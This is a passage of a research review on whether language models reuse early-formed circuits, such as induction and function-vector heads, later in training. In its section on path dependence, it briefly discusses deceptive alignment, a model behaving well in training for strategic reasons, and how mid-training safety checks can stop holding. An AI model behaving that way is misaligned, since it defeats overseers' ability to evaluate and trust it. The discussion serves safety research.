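| New task | From the concentrated circuit | From the distributed circuit | From scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
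| Multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |
| Addition, then add 7 | 204 | 224 | 1,356 |
| Addition, then a fixed shuffle of the answers | 560 | 464 | 1,308 |

The last two tasks are the closest to the old route in the toy model, because the network can keep its features for addition and learn only a new way to read them out. Transfer is therefore much faster than training from scratch, regardless of how the circuit is spread out. Subtraction uses the same angles but combines them differently, which requires new features in the hidden layers. Multiplication needs a different representation, and having learned addition slowed the network down. Existing circuitry does not always help, and the network may have to undo some of it.

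Much of the concentrated circuit's advantage in learning subtraction came from its spare neurons. When Sager and colleagues removed them, without hurting performance on addition, the time to learn subtraction rose from 652 to 1,204 epochs. That increase is about two thirds of the gap between the two kinds of circuit. The new time is close to the 1,300 epochs that networks needed from scratch in the same set of runs. But spare neurons alone can't explain the advantage, since all the neurons in an untrained network are spare. The network probably benefited from having both the old circuit and some room to add to it. Faster learning after pretraining is therefore weak evidence of reuse unless researchers also check which neurons the network uses for the new task.

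### How much does the order of training matter?

If early mechanisms can block later ones or make them easier to learn, the final network may depend on the order in which it learned them. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, explain what this would mean for AI safety. They define path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training, and describe two extremes without committing to either.

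In a strongly path-dependent world, circuits that form early are never deleted, and the final model still uses them for the parts of the task they originally solved. Developers can therefore learn a lot about the finished model by checking it halfway through training, for example to see whether it answers questions honestly, even if it becomes much more capable afterward. Early interventions can also have lasting effects. But the circuits that form vary from run to run, so two laboratories using slightly different procedures might get models with very different properties, and a safe result would be harder to reproduce.

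In a weakly path-dependent world, training often replaces clumsy early circuits with better ones, and different runs produce similar final models. A property that looked stable for most of training can disappear near the end, so a check at the halfway point is weak evidence about the final model. An early intervention may leave only a "shallow patch" that later training removes. But results should carry over more easily between laboratories, and it may be possible to predict the final model from a general preference, such as one for small circuits, without following each step of training.

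Hebbar and Hubinger are particularly worried about "general intelligence circuitry", which would form late, handle more cases with fewer parameters than the older circuits, and replace many of them. In the toy model, a new feature that covers every case can grow very slowly for a long time and then displace an old feature that covers nearly all of them. A safety check based on the old feature would have been accurate when researchers made it but wrong by the end of training. Hubinger has also argued that the likelihood of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training for strategic reasons, depends on how much the path training takes affects the final model.

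Each of the two extremes combines a claim about whether early mechanisms survive with a claim about whether training runs differ, and one may hold without the other. In the toy model, training from the same small starting weights always favors the old feature, so an early mechanism survives even though the runs don't differ. Induction heads may be similar. One commenter on the post pointed out that they form at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes. This is evidence against path dependence in the sense of variation between runs, but it doesn't show that later training replaces them. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether consistency over time and consistency between runs are related.

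A network's internal structure can also depend on its training history more than its behaviour does. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small image networks from identical starting weights. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then received the same training on all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their internal representations still differed by an average of 0.139 on a scale where 0 means complete agreement, and they gave different answers to about 3% of the images.

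In five pairs that Mutlu trained for longer, the difference was 0.190 after 50,000 shared updates, so it showed no sign of fading. This is good evidence that training history can leave a lasting trace in networks of this kind. It is less clear how much the trace matters, because new classifiers trained on the two networks' representations with 500 labelled examples per digit performed almost equally well. The score doesn't identify which early circuits survived, if any did.

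Another commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post suggested that some training processes are strongly path-dependent and others are not. A second agreed, and added that choosing the training process is therefore an important way to intervene. Two others disagreed about whether a small network showed path dependence. It had trained for about 100 steps with a penalty on large weights, and its unusual decision boundary lasted for at least 5,000 more steps after the penalty was removed. The one who objected accepted that a deliberate push can change the outcome, but reserved the term for differences that arise in the normal course of training.

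Another commenter expected the largest effects where a model's behaviour influences its training data. In reinforcement learning, a model that rarely tries an action gets little feedback on it, so an early habit can reinforce itself. In ordinary pretraining, the text is the same whatever the model predicts. An assistant's post-training may therefore be more path-dependent than its pretraining, even though both use gradient descent.

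## Do later abilities run on circuits and representations that formed earlier?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Fittschen and colleagues. They trained a model (the donor), reset everything tied to its vocabulary, and trained it again on English. The reset covered the tokenizer (the scheme that divides text into tokens), the embeddings and the output layer, so any advantage over a network that started from random weights had to come from the donor's attention heads and MLP layers.

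### A circuit that survives a change of vocabulary

Some donors trained on ordinary text in English, German or Turkish. Others trained on English with every word replaced by its part of speech, or on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of brackets in which every opening bracket must eventually close but pairs of different types may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". The second stage was always in English. After 10 million words of it, perplexity was 45% lower with the best English donor than with the random start. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) The reduction was 37% with the best Turkish donor, 35% with German, 20% with parts of speech and 11% with Shuffle-Dyck. Most of the benefit therefore didn't require a donor trained on English.

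The English donor's advantage tracked the difference in induction heads between the two networks. In one set of runs, it peaked at about 30% while only the network with the donor's weights had induction heads. It then shrank quickly between about 15 and 30 million words, as the randomly initialized network developed its own.

The grafting experiments introduced earlier show that the circuit caused most of this advantage. The table gives the share of the donor's advantage that each network had after 30 million words of the second stage.

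| Components | Copied into a random network | Re-randomised in the donor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and 2 previous-token heads | 64% | 28% |
| First layer and 4 induction heads | 39% | 14% |
| First layer and all 6 circuit heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and 6 random heads | 37% | 28% |
| 6 circuit heads without the first layer | 15% | 59% |

Adding all six circuit heads to the first layer raises the share by 65 percentage points, while adding six random heads from the same layers raises it by 23. The circuit heads need little from the first MLP layer beyond the fixed vector mentioned earlier. When the researchers replaced that layer's whole output with its average, the previous-token and induction heads they tested still attended to the right positions.

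This let Fittschen and colleagues write the whole circuit by hand. The model encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key through an angle proportional to that position. If a head's query and key are otherwise the same everywhere, the strength of the match depends only on the distance Δ between the two tokens. They set the fastest-rotating pairs so that each adds an amount proportional to cos(θ(Δ − 1)) to the match, where θ is the pair's speed of rotation. These terms all peak at Δ = 1, so the head attends to the previous token. With this step and the others written into random weights, the network reached a perplexity of 70.5, against 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for the random start, which is 102% of the donor's advantage.

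The locations of the heads also suggest that the network kept the old circuit. The induction heads common to all three runs from the English donor were already in the donor. The Shuffle-Dyck donor had no induction heads, and its three runs developed them in 19 different places.

After 300 million words, the English donor's head start had shrunk to less than 1%, within the noise, while the best Shuffle-Dyck donor was still 3% ahead for reasons that remain unclear. But the network that started from random weights had caught up by forming its own circuit, so the other network could still have been using the circuit it inherited, even after that circuit stopped giving it an advantage.

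Early training can also hurt later learning. After 10 or 30 million words of second-stage training, perplexity was 24% to 51% worse with donors trained on only a million words of natural language than with the random start, and nobody yet knows why.

The experiment covers only one circuit in one small design. That circuit does the same job in both stages, so the experiment provides little evidence about changes in function.

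### From brackets to English

A change of function is more plausible in an earlier experiment, because the attention heads formed on brackets and later contributed to English. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model for 500 steps on Shuffle-Dyck, a language of brackets, and then for 10,000 steps on web text. Before the switch, they identified the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. After the English training, they disabled the other half.

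The remaining half of the heads predicted English better than randomly chosen halves did, and much better than the half the researchers had disabled. It was also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The researchers picked the heads before the model trained on any English, so this is evidence that the earlier circuitry persisted. It doesn't show that the heads perform the same operation on sentences as on brackets, and the result could partly reflect head positions that matter for any kind of text.

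Hu and colleagues also found that a one-billion-parameter model that began with Shuffle-Dyck needed 33% fewer tokens to reach the same loss as an ordinary model (1.10 billion in total, compared with 1.63 billion). Starting with random strings made the smaller model worse, so the benefit depended on what the preliminary training contained.

Later work has weakened the practical claim. The 33% figure came from a single run. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) repeated the experiment in six European languages, with several model sizes, two tokenizers and three random seeds per set-up. For the smallest models, pre-pretraining helped with every seed in seven of eight English set-ups, but in only 13 of 40 set-ups in the other five languages. In another 21, it helped with some seeds and hurt with others, and in the remaining six it hurt with every seed.

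*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the gains from preliminary training depend on a poor initialization. It reproduced an experiment in which training a model first on patterns from cellular automata, grids of cells that update according to a fixed rule, lowered perplexity by 5.4%. Changing only the scale of the random numbers in the initial embeddings improved the model without preliminary training by 9.0% and eliminated the difference between the two models.

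Adding the preliminary phase to a fixed amount of natural language helped at 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not at a billion. When total computation was fixed, so that the phase took computation away from training on natural language, it never gave a lower loss on text. Even repeating the same 100 million tokens of text was a better use of the computation.

These results count against preliminary training as a way to save data, but a mechanism can persist without reducing the data needed later. Another finding by Stern and colleagues bears more directly on reuse. Their models began to get worse at the first-phase material as soon as training switched to natural language. Some loss is unsurprising for brackets, whose tokens never appear again. But the models also got worse at computer code, which shares most of its tokens with ordinary text, so Stern and colleagues argue that later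 training was gradually overwriting what the models had learned.

This is compatible with the induction circuit's survival. Ordinary text is full of repetition, so an induction circuit keeps lowering the loss after the switch, while a mechanism that handles only brackets or code does not. Keeping the early material as 5% of every later batch prevented the forgetting, which also suggests that a mechanism lasts when training continues to reward it.

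### Do copying heads turn into task heads?

A language model given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" can answer "Cairo". Induction alone can't produce this answer, because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt to copy. Instead, certain attention heads write a function vector, a compact representation of the task in the examples. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make it perform the task without useful examples.

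Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models. To score a head, they gave the model examples with the answers shuffled, replaced the head's output with its average output on correct examples, and measured how much this helped the model answer correctly. The top 2% of heads on this score barely overlapped with the top 2% for induction, and in seven of the models they didn't overlap at all.

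Removing function-vector heads badly damaged the models' ability to learn a task from examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads if the researchers kept the strongest function-vector heads.

Many function-vector heads nevertheless seem to start as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt examined checkpoints of seven Pythia models, an open family often used to study training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended up carrying function vectors had strong induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

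Yin and Steinhardt favor the explanation that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. Alternatively, the heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention serves more purposes. The stepping-stone account also doesn't cover the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

The evidence is correlational either way. The checkpoints show the same head in one role and then another, but not that the first role helped the second develop. Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to see what happens to the function-vector heads.

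In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model from scratch but left out of the loss every token that induction could have predicted from an earlier repeated pair, about 32% of the total, so the model got no direct reward for copying. After 5,000 steps, it continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so the smaller amount of training signal did not cause the drop.

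The model with suppressed copying still learned tasks from examples. Across 34 tasks that require more than copying, it averaged 19.5% accuracy, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The ability emerged at a similar point in training in both models. Function-vector heads still formed in the model with suppressed copying and still mattered causally.

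So function vectors can form without the sudden appearance of strong induction heads. This makes the stepping-stone account less likely but doesn't rule it out. Some induction-like attention remained, with one head scoring above 80% at some point in training, compared with 12 heads in the ordinary model. Training may also build function-vector heads from induction heads when those are available, and by another route otherwise.

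The experiments also do not rule out a common cause for induction and function-vector heads. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into the same network with its original random weights. The highest induction score in the random network rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the strongest induction heads at the end of ordinary training. Random starting weights may therefore make some heads suited to induction before training. If the same weights also make those heads suited to function vectors, both roles would appear in the same heads without one leading to the other.

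A more decisive test would start from an ordinary checkpoint at around step 1,000 and re-randomise only the heads that normally later carry function vectors. If those heads then developed function vectors later than usual, or if different heads developed them instead, the original heads' history as induction heads would probably have mattered. Re-randomising an equal number of other heads would provide a control. Restoring the original random weights, instead of drawing new ones, would help separate the effect of training from that of the starting point.

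### Tracking objects after fine-tuning

Post-training starts from a network that already has many abilities, so there is more to reuse. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how models keep track of objects. In each prompt, they told the model what was in seven boxes, with sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", and then asked what one of the boxes contained.

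In the base model Llama-7B, a circuit of 72 attention heads answered 66% of the questions correctly, the same as the full model, when the output of every other head was fixed at its average. The heads work in four groups. The first three locate the statement about the right box and pass its position along, and the last uses that position to attend to the object and retrieve it.

The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model:

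| Model | Further training | Full model | Same 72 heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, adjusting a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, adjusting all the weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 1% or less. The old circuit accounts for nearly all of Vicuna's performance and close to nine tenths of the arithmetic models'. It also works better in the arithmetic models than in the base model, so the extra training preserved the circuit and improved it. When Prakash and colleagues transferred activations from the fine-tuned circuits into the base model, the base model improved, so the old and new versions still use compatible formats.

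This is persistence with improvement, because the circuit tracks objects both before and after fine-tuning. The additional heads may be more relevant to exaptation. When the researchers searched for the full circuits in the arithmetic models, they found about 175 heads, including roughly the original 72. The other hundred or so already existed in the base model but weren't part of its circuit. If they did something else there, fine-tuning gave them a new function, but finding out would require a separate study.

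### A direction with a new effect

The case that best fits exaptation involves a direction linked to backtracking. Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning they stop partway through a solution, write "Wait" and try another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, using a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from the base model Llama-3.1-8B.

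They had the reasoning model solve 300 problems and used another model to mark where the reasoning model backtracked. They then ran the same text through the base model and recorded its activations shortly before each of those places, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. They subtracted the average activation over all the text from these activations to get a direction.

Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack far more often, but adding it to the base model had no such effect, even though the direction came from the base model's activations. The researchers also computed a direction from the reasoning model, and it didn't make the base model backtrack either. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

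Ward and colleagues projected the direction onto the output vocabulary and found that it didn't strongly promote words associated with backtracking, so it doesn't simply raise the probability of the word "Wait". Random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" somewhat more often, but its effect was much smaller than the direction's.

These results match the definition of exaptation more closely than the induction and object-tracking results do. The direction existed before reasoning training, a similar direction existed afterwards, and it now affected behaviour in a way it hadn't in the base model. In a shorter account on LessWrong, Ward, Lin and colleagues propose that the base model had already learned to keep track of some concept, and that reasoning training taught the model to backtrack in response to it. On this interpretation, only the connection from the representation to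 behaviour is new. The small addition networks described earlier similarly kept their features for adding and learned a different way to read out the answer.

The case is still incomplete. Ward and colleagues don't know what concept the direction represents, and their tests of whether it is something like uncertainty were inconclusive. Without knowing what the direction did in the base model, nobody can say exactly how its function changed. The direction is also active across much of the text and doesn't reliably coincide with backtracking. Adding a moderate amount of it causes backtracking but adding a small amount doesn't, so the model probably combines several signals.

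A stronger test than steering would be to remove the direction from the reasoning model's activations and check whether spontaneous backtracking declines. The result also comes from a single model, so it is best seen as showing that this kind of reuse can happen, and we don't know how often it does.

### Does post-training draw out abilities or teach new ones?

Ward and colleagues' result is relevant to a wider dispute about whether post-training gives models new abilities or only makes them use abilities they already had. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* compares the features of base and fine-tuned models and concludes that training repurposes existing reasoning capabilities instead of creating new ones, at least for models that learn by imitating written-out reasoning.

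Its main evidence comes from blocking the gradient during training. The reasoning ability disappeared when the researchers blocked the gradient for features that both models share, but remained when they blocked it for features found only in the base model. This is good evidence that learning to reason depends on the shared features. It is weaker evidence that the base model could already reason, because a new ability built from old features would depend on them just as much.

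*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tests this by limiting how much of the model can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. In a billion-parameter model, 10,000 parameters is 0.001% of the total. That few parameters can hardly contain a complex new mechanism, so most of what produces the improvement must already be in the network. Some of the early improvement may also come from learning what kind of answer the task expects.

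*Bits That Count* argues that both happen and that researchers can tell them apart by measuring how much information a model absorbs. The measure, excess description length, counts the bits of generally useful information that training adds to the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops the measure's formal basis.

Selecting a skill a model already has should take less information than teaching it something new. Picking one skill out of 1,024 takes only 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while teaching 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts takes about 1,000 bits, because knowing some doesn't help predict the others. In the experiments, a single example was sometimes enough to unlock much of a model's best performance on a task it could already do. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. The researchers also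 varied whether the model had relevant prior knowledge and found that this caused the difference.

On this evidence, the claim that post-training only draws out existing abilities is too strong as a general rule, but it may well be right for many of the abilities people notice in assistants, particularly those that appear after very little training.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that imitation and reinforcement learning can each draw out old abilities or create new ones, so assigning one role to each method is too coarse. The paper instead distinguishes training that makes a model more reliable at things it could already do from training that expands what it can do. Which of these happens depends on the training signal and on where the candidate answers come from. For example, a model that learns only from its own occasional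 successes may mainly become more consistent, while one that learns from a stronger model's solutions may acquire something it would practically never have produced.

Settling this dispute wouldn't show how common reuse is. If post-training only draws out a finished ability, the model uses the old mechanism more often, but the mechanism gains no new function. Exaptation requires something new, such as a connection between an existing representation and a behaviour it didn't previously affect. A newly taught ability can therefore be a better example of reuse than an existing one. A very small amount of training information could either draw out a finished ability or add a new connection, because a single connection may take only a few bits to specify. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to measure the information that training adds and trace which components and directions the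 resulting ability uses.

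## How much early circuitry is replaced, and how much apparent reuse is chance overlap?

Fittschen and colleagues' induction circuit survived a complete change of vocabulary, but their model was small and trained briefly. Larger models train on hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens after their induction heads form, which leaves plenty of time for other heads to take over the same function. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, measured this turnover in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each use about a billion parameters per token.

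### Most of the final heads arrive early, but many early heads leave

Xu tested up to ten checkpoints per model on sequences of random tokens that contained a pair "A B" and, later, a second "A". Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended from the second "A" to "B" at least 50 times as strongly as to a typical other position.

Two thirds of the final induction heads were already present after about 2% of training in Pythia, 0.3% in OLMo and 0.8% in OLMoE. But the Jaccard index between the first set of heads to pass the test and the final set (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) was only 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE.

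Both results can be true because the first ignores early heads that later drop out. In Pythia, five heads passed at about 6 billion tokens, and two of them were among the three that passed at the end. The early set therefore contained two thirds of the final heads, but only two of the six heads across both sets were shared, an overlap of a third. OLMo had the same overlap, but none of its early heads dropped out. Its final set had three heads, so it must have started with one and gained two.

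The circuits have so few heads that a single one changes the figures a lot, and there is only one training run of each model. The overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold between 30× and 100×. This is still far above chance. Pythia has 128 heads, so random sets of five and three would share 0.12 heads on average, whereas these sets share two. The final circuit keeps some of the early one and replaces the rest.

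Some of the heads that dropped out had been among the strongest. In OLMoE, the two strongest heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times, while another head rose from 25 to 165 times.

A head can lose the induction pattern and still help with induction, so Xu also ablated the declining heads and measured how often the model continued the random pattern correctly. In Pythia, ablation lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points early in training and had no measurable effect at the end. By then all three heads had become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text and contribute little.

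In OLMoE, the two strongest declining heads had begun to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token, a step that the induction circuit also needs. Ablating one of them at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large share of the final accuracy of only 4% to 5%. Ablating a head that had detected duplicates throughout training lowered it by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

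The OLMoE head stayed in the same place in the circuit but stopped doing the matching and copying it had first learned. Finding an old head in its old position is therefore not enough to show that the model is reusing the head's original mechanism.

Some circuitry persists once it forms. The number of attention-sink heads grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia and from 11 to 202 in OLMo, and no head that became a sink stopped being one.

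### The algorithm outlasts its components

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that a model can keep an algorithm while its components change. The study followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others make "John" less likely, and "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name.

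At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the full model's performance, then scored its heads for each role. The name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, as the model improved at the task or just before. Later, individual heads weakened or stopped performing their role and others took over, but the model's performance stayed roughly constant and the algorithm stayed the same. The circuit's connections usually stabilized, especially in larger models, but sometimes changed substantially even late in training.

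This evidence clearly supports only the loosest of the three levels of reuse, the survival of an algorithm. Neither study tested whether the directions that the heads read and write also persisted, so representations may have survived even where components did not.

Even the algorithm's survival is weaker evidence of inheritance than it seems, because Tigges and colleagues found similar algorithms in models of very different sizes, which share no trained weights. The algorithm may be present both early and late in one model only because it keeps lowering the loss on the training text. The old heads were still working when the new ones formed, so they may have contributed, but nobody has tested whether the new heads needed them.

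Some components may also be replaced more than others. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) studied how a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model learned to recall facts. It suggests that attention heads, particularly those specific to certain answers, may change roles while MLP layers stay more stable. Many inactive heads later became active again with specialised functions. If this pattern is general, studies that track only attention heads will overstate how much of a network is replaced.

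### An ability that gives way to another built from its parts

In the heads above, the function stayed the same while the components performing it changed. In the later experiment by Singh and colleagues, two-layer transformers kept their components but changed function, switching from copying an image's label from the context to a mixed strategy that also relied on memory.

The two strategies give different answers if the labels in the context are swapped. Suppose the model always saw character X with label 24 and character Y with label 25 during training, and a test sequence pairs X with 25 and Y with 24. A model that copies from context will label X as 25, and one that uses the mixed strategy will label it as 24. By this test, both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and the balance gradually shifted towards the mixed one.

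The copying circuit is an induction circuit, so each label carries information about the image before it, and the second layer attends to a label whose image matches the one being classified. Once the first-layer heads attend to their own position, each label carries information only about itself, and the second layer attends to the label that was paired with the image during training.

To find out which layer caused the switch, the researchers took checkpoints from throughout training and replaced their second layer and output weights with those from the end of training. After the initial plateau, copying still rose and fell almost exactly as before. When they instead fixed the first layer and the embeddings at a given checkpoint, the balance between the strategies stopped changing. The first layer therefore caused the switch, and the second served the same function in both strategies.

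This is close to reuse in the strict sense, because a mechanism persisted and came to serve a different strategy. But models that never went through a copying stage also formed useful second layers, and even a one-layer model can learn the mixed strategy. In the two-layer model, however, blocking the first layer's contribution to the second layer's values reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 59.3% (guessing gives 50%). This dependence may be a leftover from copying or just an easy solution for a network with two layers.

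Singh and colleagues call the relationship "coopetition", because the strategies share the second layer but compete for the first. Their minimal model represents the parts of the circuits as four vectors. If each vector is reduced to a single number whose correct value is 1, the loss is

loss = ((1 − abc)² + μ)(1 − dbc)² + α(ad)²

Here a is the first-layer step for copying, d is the first-layer step for the mixed strategy, and b and c are the parts both strategies share. The first two factors multiply, so either strategy can reduce the loss. The constant μ is a disadvantage that copying can't remove, and α penalises the network for using both first-layer steps at once.

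Suppose the network has learned to copy, so that a, b and c are 1 and d is 0. The loss is then μ. If μ is zero, copying persists because the loss can't be improved. If μ is positive, gradient descent slowly increases d. As d grows, the last term pushes a down, until d is 1, a is 0 and the loss is zero. Both strategies use b and c, so these parts remain after the switch. In the full simulation, d has 160 dimensions and the other vectors have 20 each, so d is slower to learn and copying comes first.

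If the model is right, copying should last when it works as well as the mixed strategy. In the original data, the matching image in the context was usually a different drawing of the same character, which made matching harder. When the researchers used an identical drawing instead, copying persisted to the end of training, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer either. So an early mechanism can be lost because it leaves a small error that another solution can remove, as in the three-weight model earlier.

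### Neurons that form early and are unlearned

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, searched a 70-million-parameter Pythia model for neurons whose activity distinguishes German from English text. They found 229 that did so accurately at some point in training. Most formed around checkpoint 10, and many had lost the ability by checkpoint 15. For most of these neurons, ablating one alone had no noticeable effect on the model's predictions at any stage, so the network had learned many German detectors that it barely used.

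One neuron in the fourth layer lasted and became important. At first it mainly raised the probability of common German words. Around the same time, the model learned to complete certain German three-token sequences, or trigrams, but it didn't yet need the neuron for this. Later neurons gradually came to depend on it. By the end of training, fixing this neuron at its average value for English text more than doubled the loss on these trigrams. Over German text in general, the increase in loss grew from 0.4% at checkpoint 20 to more than 10% at checkpoint 100.

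Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, because training built it by connecting two existing circuits. The neuron meets all three conditions for reuse: it formed early, it persisted, and ablation at different checkpoints shows that it took on a causal role it didn't have before. It still detects German, so in Anderson's terms it kept its working and gained a new use.

The researchers chose the trigrams because the neuron mattered for them, so the result doesn't show how common such connections are. The model's performance on the trigrams barely improved after the connection formed. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the connection might reduce false activations on text in other languages. Someone who examined only the finished model would find the surviving neuron but not see how many early detectors had disappeared, and could easily conclude that early detectors tend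 to be put to new uses.

### A trace that outlasts the ability

An ability can disappear from a model's behaviour but not entirely from its weights, as in the speech models in *Lost but not erased*. In one experiment, a model was trained on German for 8,400 updates and then on French. To check how much German remained, the researchers reconnected the part of the network that processes sound to the original German decoder, which turns the processed sound into words. After 4,000 French updates, the reconnected model predicted 25.9% of German tokens correctly, almost the same as the 25.4% it predicted when the sound was shuffled.

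When the model was trained on German again, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model that had learned only French. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a model that had learned English before French, so most of the advantage came from having learned German in particular, not just any earlier language. The traces of German were mainly in the first four of 12 layers, which process features of sound below the level of individual speech sounds. Swapping these layers with those of a French-only model removed a significant part of the advantage, more than swapping any of the later layers.

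On average, the trace left by early training was strongest after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates in the first language and slowly weakened with more. The researchers propose that low-level features last because changing them would disrupt everything that depends on them.

The switch to French provides some evidence about reuse for a new function. The model reached 80% accuracy in French in 30% fewer steps than one that started with French, although their final accuracies were almost equal. Something from German training therefore helped, but the layer swaps tested only the relearning of German, so they don't show that the same early layers were responsible.

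This also limits what we can conclude from fading heads and neurons, because a test of behaviour or attention can miss a mechanism that later training could bring back.

### When two tasks share most of their heads

Turnover also makes it harder to infer reuse from shared components. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) makes one of the strongest cases for reuse. It compares two tasks in GPT2-Medium, one in which the model completes a sentence with the right name and one in which it reads a list of coloured objects and gives the colour of one of them.

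The circuits for the name task and the colour task contained 32 distinct heads in total and shared 25 of them, or 78%. Random sets of the same sizes, drawn from GPT2-Medium's 384 heads, would share only about two. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use mover heads to copy an answer. In the name task, "inhibition" heads steer the mover heads away from the wrong name, while in the colour task, "content gatherer" heads steer them towards the object the question is about.

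Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the shared part works the same way in both tasks. The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, and its errors were mostly other colours from the list. They forced the three inhibition heads, and one head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, to attend to the wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit in the name task.

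This is much better evidence of reuse than overlap alone, because it shows that the mover heads respond to the same signal in a different task. But the researchers had to use their knowledge of the right answer to supply that signal, so the model was not using the whole circuit on its own. They also studied only the finished model, so they can't rule out that training developed the shared heads for both tasks at once.

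### What unrelated tasks share

Li and Subramani measured the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks. With one of their two methods, and with circuits made from the top 10% of a model's components, the overlap averaged 0.56, while random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.05. Most of the overlap is therefore not due to statistical chance, though the shared components may only be ones that every task needs.

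The way researchers divide up a model can produce much of this overlap. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has 234 components, of which only 26 are MLP layers, but these score so highly that they make up nearly all of each circuit. Two random sets of 23 of the 26 MLP layers would overlap by about 0.79. The measured averages for the two Gemma models were 0.83 and 0.88. Circuits for logic problems and for completing names were sometimes identical.

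In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One head was largely an attention sink, and the other two attended to relevant words regardless of the task.

Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, so shared MLP layers can't explain the 78% overlap they found. They also noted that the circuit for a third task, completing a date with a later year, shared essentially no heads or specific behaviours with the name circuit in the smaller GPT2 model. This comparison is a useful control, but it covers only one task. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads contribute to both tasks.

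When Li and Subramani looked at individual MLP neurons, they found almost no overlap between tasks, except between two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. Ablating a task's own neurons reduced its accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating another task's neurons did. But the neurons that mattered varied greatly from one example to the next. As in Anderson's brain-imaging data, the amount of sharing depends heavily on the size of the parts being compared.

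Measured overlap also depends on the method used to find the circuits. The circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, less than half the overlap between circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks. Researchers who use one method early in training and another later could therefore mistake a difference between methods for replacement of the circuit.

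### "Reuse" between examples of one task

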